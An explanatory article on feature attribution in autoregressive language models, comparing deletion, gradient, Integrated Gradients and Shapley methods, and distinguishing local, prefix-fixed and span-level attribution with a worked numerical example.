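# What a feature attribution explains in an autoregressive language model: single tokens, tokens given fixed earlier output, and whole spans

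## What does it mean to attribute a language model's output to its input?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. These methods take a number the model produces, such as the probability of a class, and divide it among the features of the input, which may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table, or the words of a text. Features with a positive share pushed the number up, and those with a negative share pushed it down. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which return one answer per input. They now also use them on language models to find which passage of a document supports a generated sentence, where a false statement in a summary came from, or which part of a request led to a harmful reply. Text generation complicates attribution because each token a language model generates becomes part of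 the input for the next one.

### How an autoregressive model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software around the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A model that writes this way is called autoregressive.

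Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ the tokens that the model generates. The generated prefix of token $y_t$ is the sequence of tokens generated before it, $y_{<t} = (y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) represents the model as a single function that gives the probability of the next token after any sequence of preceding tokens. The function takes the prompt and the generated prefix together as one such sequence, not as separate inputs.

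The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This factorisation is exact. If the first token of a two-token output has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the output has probability 0.1. The natural logarithms of the two token probabilities, −0.69 and −1.61, add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. The sum matters for attribution because it links the choice of one token to the production of a whole passage, and a person might want either explained.

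There is no such choice with a classifier. A sentiment classifier, for example, reads a film review and returns a score for "positive". The score is the only output, and the only features are the words of the review, none of which the classifier wrote. Each step of a language model is similar, since the model in effect classifies the text so far into one of many thousands of possible next tokens. But it does this once per token, and each token it produces becomes part of the input to all later steps. If the word "Paris" appears in the middle of a reply, it is an output when we explain why the model wrote it, but an input when we explain the word after it. To explain that later word, we therefore have to decide whether any of it can be attributed to "Paris".

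### Four ways to divide a score

Four attribution procedures recur in work on language models. To describe them in one notation, let $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_d)$ be the input features and let $f(u)$ be the score that a method divides among them. The features may be single tokens or larger units such as sentences. All four procedures depend on some notion of a feature's absence, though this is hard to see in one of them.

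Leave-one-out deletion removes a feature, runs the model again and records the change in the score:

$$\phi_i = f(u) - f(u_{\setminus i})$$

Here $u_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, an early application to language, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words received negative scores. For example, erasing "skip" from the favourable remark "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" improved the model's prediction, presumably because the word usually signals a bad film. Deletion can miss the importance of redundant features. If a prompt states the same fact twice, removing either statement may change nothing, and both then score near zero although the model depends on having one of them.

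Attribution also depends on what replaces the missing feature. Deleting a word shifts the position of everything after it, so many experimenters mask the word instead, replacing it with a neutral placeholder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines input attribution as a leave-one-out difference in a token's logit, and requires the altered input to resemble the training data. Otherwise the measured change reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar text, and may be a poor measure of the feature's effect.

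Gradient times input avoids the repeated runs. The gradient of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = u_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(u)}{\partial u_i}$$

A token is a discrete symbol and has no gradient, so for text the calculation uses the token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it inside the model. It multiplies each coordinate of the vector by the output's gradient with respect to that coordinate, then adds up the products. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to do this for all features. The method implicitly compares the input with an input of zeros, but a rate of change at one point can mislead about the effect of a large change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives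 the example of $f(u) = 1 - \max(0, 1-u)$, which rises from 0 at $u=0$ to 1 at $u=1$ and then stays flat. At $u=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature receives no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raises the function from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients was their remedy. The user picks a baseline $u'$, an input that stands for the absence of information; for text models Sundararajan and colleagues suggest embeddings of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies its average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

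$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (u_i - u'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(u' + \alpha(u-u')\big)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ marks the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over usually 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. For the flat function above, the path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope, so the feature receives the full credit of 1.

With the exact integral, the shares add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline:

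$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(u) - f(u')$$

This property is called completeness. By the chain rule, the score changes with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the sum over features of gradient times distance. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 shows that the total change in the score equals the sum of the attributions. Completeness constrains only the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that every smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same sum, but the individual features' shares depend on the path.

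Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The method needs a value $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, namely the score when only those features are present and the rest are masked. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

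$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Shapley values are complete too, because they sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that they are the only additive division of the score that matches the output exactly, gives nothing to missing features, and never lowers a feature's share when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. The proof takes the function $v$ as given, however, and different ways of filling in absent features lead to different Shapley values. Computing them exactly requires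 scoring all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features, so for long prompts practitioners sample orderings of the features at random.

The procedures can disagree even on a function with two features. Sarpong and Commey take $f(u_1, u_2) = u_1 u_2$ at the point (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each feature one half. Leave-one-out deletion gives each feature 1, because removing either one reduces the score from 1 to 0. Gradient times input also gives each feature 1. Under these two methods the attributions add up to 2, although the score rose by only 1. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature changes between baseline and input.

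The two complete methods can also give different attributions. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(u_1, u_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, conceded that a preference for either result is "somewhat subjective".

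Attribution scores are a claim about the model, whichever procedure produces them, and their faithfulness is how well they match the effect of changing the features on the score being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A highlighted word may seem right to a reader but have no effect on what the model computed. They found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature and argued for measuring it by degree rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict, because every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs. Madsen and colleagues have since proposed a definition relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. It requires that the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within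 the tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The second requirement is more demanding and favours models such as their own Steerling-8B, which learned from partly masked text. A standard autoregressive model is not trained this way, so tests of its explanations always leave some doubt about the effect of the replacement text itself.

### The attribution contract

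None of the four formulas settles what $f$ is, which tokens count as features, or what happens to the remaining tokens in the meantime. For a classifier these matters have obvious answers. For a language model they do not, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, argues that an attribution score has no definite meaning until somebody states them. The attribution contract is Nguyen's name for the full statement. It has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

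- The score is the number that attribution divides, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability.
- The conditioning says what the calculation holds fixed.
- The output is the thing under explanation: one generated token, or a span of them.
- The process is the way the model generates. Autoregressive models write from left to right, whereas diffusion language models fill in or refine a text over several rounds and may have no "next token" to explain.
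- The eligible features are the parts of the input that may receive credit.

The score can look like a technicality once one has chosen the output, but it affects the answer. The log-probability of a token $y$ equals its logit minus a term that depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary:

$$\log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_{w} e^{z_w}$$

If a word in the prompt raises every logit by the same amount, it gets credit when the score is the logit of $y$ but none when the score is the log-probability, because the probabilities don't change.

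A token is held fixed if it stays in the text at its actual value in every run of the model and receives no attribution. Leave-one-out deletion never removes a fixed token. In Integrated Gradients, a fixed token's baseline equals its real embedding, so its embedding stays constant along the path. The token still affects the model's predictions. Excluding a token from attribution does not by itself make it fixed, because an experimenter could let the model rewrite its earlier words under a changed prompt and still give those words no attribution.

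For autoregressive models the contract yields three main targets.

| Target | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token attribution | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned attribution | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | generated prefix $y_{<t}$ | prompt |
| Span-level attribution | $\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x)$ | recorded output $y_{1:T}$ | prompt |

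The first two targets use the same score to explain the same token, but differ in whether the model's own earlier words can receive attribution. The third uses a different score, the sum over all tokens from the factorisation. For this target, every run keeps the recorded output fixed and measures how probable it is under a changed prompt, without generating new text.

In Nguyen's example, a model is given the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and writes "Le chien est noir". Local next-token attribution gives most of the credit for "noir" to the model's own preceding words, "Le chien est", because they do much to determine what kind of word can follow. Prompt-conditioned attribution keeps those words in place but gives them no credit, so the credit concentrates on "black". Both attributions can be correct for the same run of the same model. Tracing the meaning of "noir" requires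 the prompt-conditioned one, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the local one that the prompt hardly mattered. Span-level attribution explains all four French words at once, so "dog" can receive credit through "chien" and "black" through "noir".

Nguyen, who works at Guide Labs and is also a co-author of the paper by Madsen and colleagues, published the framework in May 2026 as a single-author preprint and has since added experiments in which changing one part of the contract changes how the prompt tokens rank. The experiments use only Integrated Gradients, mainly on two models, with 120 short questions. The definitions do not depend on the measurements, so they can be useful even to a reader who doubts the results. Nguyen does not claim that the list of targets is exhaustive or that the contract determines which question to ask.

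### A running example

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A prompt contains a fact, K, and other text that stays fixed. The model then writes two one-token words, each either A or B. In the run to be explained, K was present and the model wrote A A. The table gives the probability of A at each step, with K present and with K masked.

| Probability that the model writes A | K present | K masked |
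|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Second word, after A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Second word, after B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second word, first word masked | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The probability of B is one minus the figure shown. In the last row, the model receives a placeholder in place of the first word, and the figures are what it outputs for that input. They are not an average of the rows for A and B, and a real model's figures need not equal that average.

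## Which of the tokens before it explain a single generated token?

When the model in the running example writes its second A, the fact K in the prompt and the A it has just written could each explain the choice. Local next-token attribution can credit both, because it divides $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ among all the tokens before $y_t$ and holds none of them fixed.

The generated prefix often deserves much of that credit, partly because of grammar. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input tends to give the most credit to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which rules out "bark" and "barks". In this example "from" is part of the prompt, but it would constrain the next word just as much if the model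 had written it. Tokens are also often parts of words, so a model that has written "photosynth" will almost certainly continue with "esis", whatever the prompt was. Once a reply has introduced a name, the model can also copy the name from that earlier sentence instead of from the prompt.

Local attribution therefore suits questions about what the model did at one step, such as why a reply started repeating itself, why a verb has the wrong ending, or whether a wrong digit follows from an earlier digit in the same output. It is poorly suited to finding where in a source document a claim came from, because the later words of a claim depend heavily on its first words.

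### The second A in the running example

The eligible features are K and the first word, and the rest of the prompt stays in place. The probability that the second word is A is 0.95 with both features present, 0.90 with K masked, 0.60 with the first word masked, and 0.30 with both masked. Deletion gives

$$\phi_K = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} = 0.054, \qquad \phi_{\text{first word}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.60} = 0.460$$

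The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. On these figures the first word matters more than eight times as much as K. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can arrive:

$$\phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{0.60}{0.30} + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right] = 0.374$$

$$\phi_{\text{first word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{0.90}{0.30} + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right] = 0.779$$

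The Shapley values add up to 1.153, which is $\ln(0.95/0.30)$, the full difference between having both features and neither. The deletion scores add up to only 0.514 because the two features are partly redundant. K doubles the probability of A when the first word is missing but hardly changes it when the first word is present. Deletion measures K's effect only when the first word is present, whereas Shapley values average its effect over both cases.

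Both methods give the first word more credit, which is correct for this question. Neither calculation uses the fact that K also made the first A more likely, because the score is for the second word alone.

### An older form of the question, from machine translation

Machine translation researchers were separating these two kinds of credit before chat models became common. In their models, an encoder read the source sentence, and a decoder wrote the translation one token at a time, using both the encoder's output and the translation so far (the prefix). Because the source and the prefix entered by different routes, it was natural to ask how much each contributed. A model that makes too little use of the source can produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with it, an error known as hallucination.

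Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the split with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the logit of the most probable next token and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a neuron's amount among that neuron's inputs and keeps the total constant. Scaled to a total of 1, the contributions at step $t$ satisfy

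$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

At the first step there is no prefix, so the source gets all the credit. The team counted only positive contributions, because the maps looked unreasonable to them when they included negative ones too. Readers therefore cannot tell from the shares whether a word counted against the prediction.

In English-to-French models tested on 1,000 sentences of equal length, the prefix's share grew as the translation proceeded and jumped at the token that ends the sentence. Voita and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words come next but places more demands on fluency. When they replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence, even one unrelated token lowered the source's share at all later positions. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs instead of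 one million, relied more on the source. So did models trained to depend less on a perfect prefix, for instance with a tenth of the target words replaced by random ones.

These results were averages over a test set. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) produced a separate map for every predicted token. Their method, ALTI+, writes the output of each attention block as a sum of vectors, one for each token it reads from, and measures a token's contribution by how close its vector is to the sum. Multiplying these contributions through the layers gives the contribution of every source token and every prefix token. ALTI+ thus measures how representations mix inside the network rather than dividing a log-probability among the tokens. The decoder often attended to the source's end-of-sentence marker and final full stop, which have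 no content of their own, and Ferrando and colleagues concluded that this let information from the prefix through. A prediction can therefore depend mainly on the prefix even when attention to a source token is high.

Most current language models have no separate encoder, so anyone who wants to measure the prompt's and the generated prefix's shares of the attribution has to mark where the prompt ends and the prefix begins.

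### How much credit goes to the prefix?

Nguyen measured the shares for OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions, in at most 16 tokens each, always taking the most probable next token. Nguyen then ran Integrated Gradients for the generated tokens with a baseline of zeros and summed the absolute values of the attributions.

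| Part of the input | Average share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the question, and the chat template is the set of markers that separate the parts of a conversation. The model's own earlier words received slightly more credit than the question, which received 25%. This fairly describes what the next token depended on, but the 25% doesn't measure the question's influence on the whole answer, because the question also influenced the words in the prefix.

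The largest share went to tokens that mean almost nothing. Nguyen says much of it comes from an attention sink at the marker that opens the sequence. Attention is how a language model's layers bring information from earlier positions to the current one. It is split among many heads that work in parallel, and each head distributes weights that sum to one. The usual explanation of sinks is that a head with nothing relevant to read must still put its weight somewhere, and during training it learns to put that weight on the first token. The token can matter a good deal to the computation, since removing it disturbs the heads that rely on it, but it contains no information about the answer.

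Integrated Gradients may enlarge the effect. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) followed the gradient in LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small Meta model, along the path from a baseline of zeros to the actual embeddings. The text described a person, and the explained token was the political label "liberal". At the actual input, the gradient highlighted the word "Columbia". About one per cent of the way along the path, where the input is almost blank, it was concentrated on the first few positions and fell off roughly exponentially after them. The gradients there were also large enough to dominate the integral, so the final map gave early tokens more weight than "Columbia". Nguyen used the same kind of baseline, so some of the 36% may reflect how the model treats nearly blank input rather than how it processed the question, though nobody has measured how much.

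Without the template tokens, the prefix would have about 45% of the remaining attribution on Nguyen's averages, the question 39% and the system prompt 16%. The order is the same, but the percentages are clearly not universal. They come from one model, one attribution method and short factual answers, in which no explained token had more than 15 generated tokens before it. If the pattern from machine translation carries over, the prefix would take a larger share in longer replies. Integrated Gradients also fails completeness on this model, so the figures are shares of the attribution it produced and do not account for the full change in the score. The score in these runs was the token's logit, although Nguyen defines local attribution with a log-probability.

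### Logit, log-probability or probability

A higher log-probability always means a higher probability, but attribution depends on how a score changes with the input, and the gradients of the three scores differ. Let $\nabla$ be the gradient with respect to the input embeddings. The gradient of the logit is $\nabla z_y$, which involves the explained token alone. The log-probability subtracts a term for the whole vocabulary, and differentiating it gives

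$$\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla z_y - \sum_w p(w)\,\nabla z_w = \sum_w p(w)\,\big(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_w\big)$$

The last form follows because the probabilities sum to one. In this form, the log-probability's gradient is an average of comparisons between the explained token and each alternative, weighted by the alternative's probability. A prompt word that raises the logits of all the likely candidates, as "French" might in a request for an answer in French, therefore receives a low attribution. The gradient also almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain of $y$, because the alternatives then have hardly any weight.

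For the probability itself, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p(y) = p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

At any one input, the factor $p(y)$ is the same for every feature, so gradient times input ranks the tokens identically for probability and log-probability. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because it adds up gradients along a path, and $p(y)$ changes along that path. Near the blank baseline, the generated token is usually improbable, so the small $p(y)$ scales down the gradients there when the score is the probability, but not when it is the log-probability.

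To compare the three scores, Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens by each one, using the same model and questions. The Spearman correlation in the table is 1 for two identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The overlap is the fraction of the five highest-ranked tokens that two rankings share.

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
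| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

When the same method explains the same token, once using the log-probability and once using the probability, the two lists of the five most important prompt tokens share about two tokens on average. All three correlations are slightly below the 0.63 that Nguyen found after fixing the prefix without changing the score. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the scores themselves. Numerical error in Integrated Gradients could add to it on a model where completeness fails, and the comparison does not include repeated runs of one score to show how stable its ranking is. The formulas guarantee that the scores can differ, but the size of the difference was measured only for this model and method.

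### Why this token and not another?

The log-probability compares the explained token with everything else the model could have written. Often a person has one alternative in mind. Yin and Neubig therefore explain why a model predicted a token $a$ rather than a chosen alternative $b$, which they call the foil. In the notation used here, the score is

$$f = z_a - z_b = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

The vocabulary term is the same for both tokens and cancels, so logits and log-probabilities give the same score. Any of the earlier procedures can divide this score among the features. Under deletion, a feature's share is how much removing it lowers the log-probability of $a$ minus how much removing it lowers that of $b$.

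In the example of the dog that should stop barking, the contrast reduces the credit given to "from". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop". All three verb forms end in "-ing", so "from" supports them about equally and cannot explain the choice between them. The local map correctly marks "from" as important, but it mixes evidence for the word's form with evidence for its meaning.

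The running example has a two-word vocabulary, so B is the only possible foil. The next table shows how three scores for the second A are divided among the tokens before it. It omits the logit of A, which we can't recover from the probabilities because adding the same constant to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Score | Deletion: K | Deletion: first word | Shapley: K | Shapley: first word |
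|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| Log-probability of A | 0.054 | 0.460 | 0.374 | 0.779 |
| Log-odds of A over B | 0.747 | 2.539 | 1.000 | 2.792 |

The rows are on different scales, so only the proportions are comparable. The first word has a larger attribution than K in every row, but the ratio varies. Under deletion, its attribution is 7 times K's for the probability, 8.5 times for the log-probability and 3.4 times for the contrast. K's share of the Shapley total is 27%, 32% and 26% respectively. These two features are far enough apart that their order doesn't change, but shifts of this size can reorder dozens of prompt tokens with similar attributions.

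To test whether contrastive explanations identify better evidence, Yin and Neubig used pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" determines the choice of "themselves" over "herself". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 types of sentence and checked how highly each explanation ranked it, for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design. Contrastive explanations did better overall, and in most cases the improvement was larger when the deciding word was further from the target. The ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. The test assumes that the model relies on the deciding word, so an accurate explanation would score poorly if the model chose the right pronoun some other way.

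In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Without an explanation, they were right 61.4% of the time. This rose to 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. With deletion, it was 63.1% for the ordinary version and 64.6% for the contrastive one. Yin and Neubig report that both advantages for the contrastive versions are statistically significant, but they are small. Even with the best explanation, the students misjudged the model about a third of the time.

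A contrastive explanation also depends on the foil, the alternative token chosen for comparison. The foils "crying" and "walking" gave different explanations for the same token in the same sentence, and there is no neutral foil. The method therefore suits specific questions, such as why a model wrote "he" and not "she", but is awkward for scanning a long text when nobody has particular alternatives in mind.

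### Scores for the whole distribution

Sometimes the token that the model happened to write is of little interest. A translator may have several good ways to begin a phrase, and explaining the one it chose says little about what shaped the options. One can then explain the whole set of next-token probabilities. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as the second becomes a worse substitute for the first:

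$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, use it to track how a prediction develops as the model sees more text. They first show the model only the token just before the target, then the last two, and so on up to 1,023. At each length $c$ they compute the divergence $D_c$ between the prediction from the longest context and the prediction from the last $c$ tokens. The token that extends the context to length $c$ gets the credit

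$$\Delta_c = D_{c-1} - D_c$$

A positive value means adding the token brought the prediction closer to the final one. The method needs only the model's probabilities, so it works without access to gradients or weights.

Because the order is fixed and nearer tokens are added first, a distant token gets credit only for what the nearer tokens have not supplied. In the running example, with masking instead of shortening, the divergence is 0.963 with neither feature, 0.017 with the first word alone and 0 with both, so the first word gets 0.946 and K gets 0.017. Shapley values average over both orders, whereas this method uses one. Cífka and Liutkus therefore warn that a high score does not mean a token is important in isolation.

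Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two versions of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, on eight English documents totaling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of between 8 and 256 tokens. Proper nouns were an exception because they kept getting easier to predict as the context grew. They were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but beyond 162 tokens GPT-J predicted them better than common nouns. Proper nouns in the context were also the most informative, which fits the idea that models copy names from far back. The average size of the scores fell roughly as a power law with distance. The models are now old, and the documents were written by people, so the results describe local attribution over a document and not over a model's own output. For generated text, Cífka and Liutkus suggest that a score based on the token actually produced may be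 preferable.

*Jacobian Scopes* offers three scores that share one calculation. Let $h$ be the vector in the model's last layer from which it computes the logits, $z = Wh$, where the matrix $W$ has one row per vocabulary token. For the embedding $u_i$ of each input token, Liu and colleagues take

$$\text{influence}_i = \left\| v^{\top}\, \frac{\partial h}{\partial u_i} \right\|$$

This is, up to a constant, the largest shift of $h$ in the direction $v$ that a small change of fixed size to the token's embedding can cause. One backward pass computes it for all tokens. The choice of $v$ determines what the method explains.

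- Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the row of $W$ for a chosen token. The influence is then the size of the gradient of that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope explains the full distribution. The gradient of the KL divergence is no use here, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the actual input and its gradient vanishes. Its curvature with respect to $h$ is available exactly from the logits, as the matrix $F = W^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})W$, and Fisher Scope takes as $v$ the direction in which $F$ is largest. Moving $h$ that way changes the distribution most.
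- Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of $h$ itself and explains the model's confidence. If $h$ becomes longer without turning, all differences between logits grow in proportion and the distribution becomes more sharply peaked.

All three give sizes without a sign, so they can rank tokens but can't show whether a token supports or opposes the generated one. The sizes also don't add up to any score.

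The case studies used LLaMA-3.2 models. When the model translated a line of Dante word for word, Fisher Scope linked each English word to its Italian counterpart. For a phrase with no word-for-word match, it spread the influence over several Italian words. On a series of numbers from a chaotic system, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values, which suggests that the model was continuing the series by matching it to similar earlier patterns.

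In a larger comparison on six small models, Liu and colleagues replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% most influential tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The targets were the last words of narrative passages and of English translations. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope caused a significantly larger fall than the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The margins were often slight. On the narrative passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the aggregate fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. The comparison also somewhat favours the Scopes, because it uses the best of three Scopes but the better of only two older methods, chosen on the same data as the test.

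Fisher and Temperature Scope still did surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct token and the test measures only that token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that move the whole distribution are the ones its likely predictions depend on. Their comparison also qualifies the worry about attention sinks, because the distortion evidently varies between models. Integrated Gradients did far worse than gradient times input on the narrative passages with LLaMA-3.2 3B, with a fall of 0.69 against 1.12, but the two were level at 1.39 on a Qwen model of the same size.

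The Scopes have the same weakness as gradient times input where the score is locally flat. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) try to fix this for the log-probability of a single next token. For each earlier token, they take a weighted sum of an estimate of how strongly the score curves with respect to that token and the KL divergence that results from masking it. They then multiply this sum by a measure of how much information flows through attention from that token to the target. The result is a single nonnegative number that combines answers to several questions.

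To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 examples, each joining a story passage to a science passage that contains the answer to a question, and checked whether HETA attributed the answer to the science passage. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, while the best competing method scored between 3.35 and 3.78. These values are hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure on attributions that sum to one, which would limit HETA's score to 1. Two other language models labeled the relevant words, so the test measures how well the attributions match those models' labels. The explained token was always the first token of the answer, before the model had generated any other text, so the experiment doesn't show how HETA would divide attribution between a prompt and the model's own earlier output.

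## What changes when the model's earlier output is held fixed?

Local attribution scores both the prompt and the model's earlier words for their influence on a token. Prompt-conditioned attribution holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, to show which parts of it made the token likely given what the model had already written. This is often what someone needs when checking a name or a date in a reply against a source document.

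### How each procedure keeps the prefix in place

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the generated prefix and $f(x, y)$ the score, and let $x'$ and $y'$ be masked or blank versions of $x$ and $y$. Leave-one-out deletion and gradient times input need no new formula when $y$ is held fixed, because the analyst computes attributions only for the prompt tokens.

For Integrated Gradients, Nguyen uses a baseline of zeros for the prompt and the real embeddings for the prefix. The path then runs from $(x', y)$ to $(x, y)$, and the attribution of prompt feature $i$ is

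$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x'),\, y\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For Shapley values, only the prompt features count as players, and the prefix is present in every coalition:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, y)$$

Here $x_S$ is the prompt with everything outside $S$ masked. Even the empty coalition includes the prefix, so the starting point is the score for a fully masked prompt followed by the model's actual earlier output.

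### Hiding the prefix's scores is a different operation

A quicker way to map the prompt alone is to compute local attributions as before and omit the prefix's scores from the display. The calculation still varies the prefix. Whether the prompt scores match those from a fixed prefix depends on the procedure. The comparison below is derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

Under leave-one-out deletion, a prompt token gets the same score whether or not the earlier output is held fixed. Local attribution scores the token as $f(x, y) - f(x_{\setminus i}, y)$, and both terms already contain the real earlier output $y$. The scores also match under gradient times input, because both cases use the same derivative at the same input. They match under Cífka and Liutkus's context-length probing too, because it adds all of the earlier output to the context before any prompt token.

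Shapley values and Integrated Gradients evaluate the model on inputs where the prefix is missing or partly blank, so hiding the prefix's scores can give different results from holding the prefix fixed. In the running example, K adds 0.693 to the log-probability of the second A if K is added before the first word, and 0.054 if it is added after. K's local Shapley value is the average, 0.374, and hiding the first word's score doesn't change it. If the first word is held fixed, K can only be added after it, so K's value is 0.054.

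| Shapley values for the second A | K | First word | Total divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local attribution | 0.374 | 0.779 | 1.153 |
| Local attribution, first word's score hidden | 0.374 | not shown | 1.153 |
| First word fixed | 0.054 | not eligible | 0.054 |

The first word's 0.779 does not pass to K when the first word becomes ineligible. In fact K's score falls as well, because the total is now much smaller. For any complete method, the totals differ by

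$$\big[f(x,y) - f(x',y')\big] - \big[f(x,y) - f(x',y)\big] = f(x',y) - f(x',y')$$

This is the effect of adding the prefix to a masked prompt, which in the example is $\ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.099$. With the prefix fixed, that amount is part of the starting score, which the method does not divide among the features. Rescaling the map to percentages would hide the change, because K is the only feature shown and would have 100% either way.

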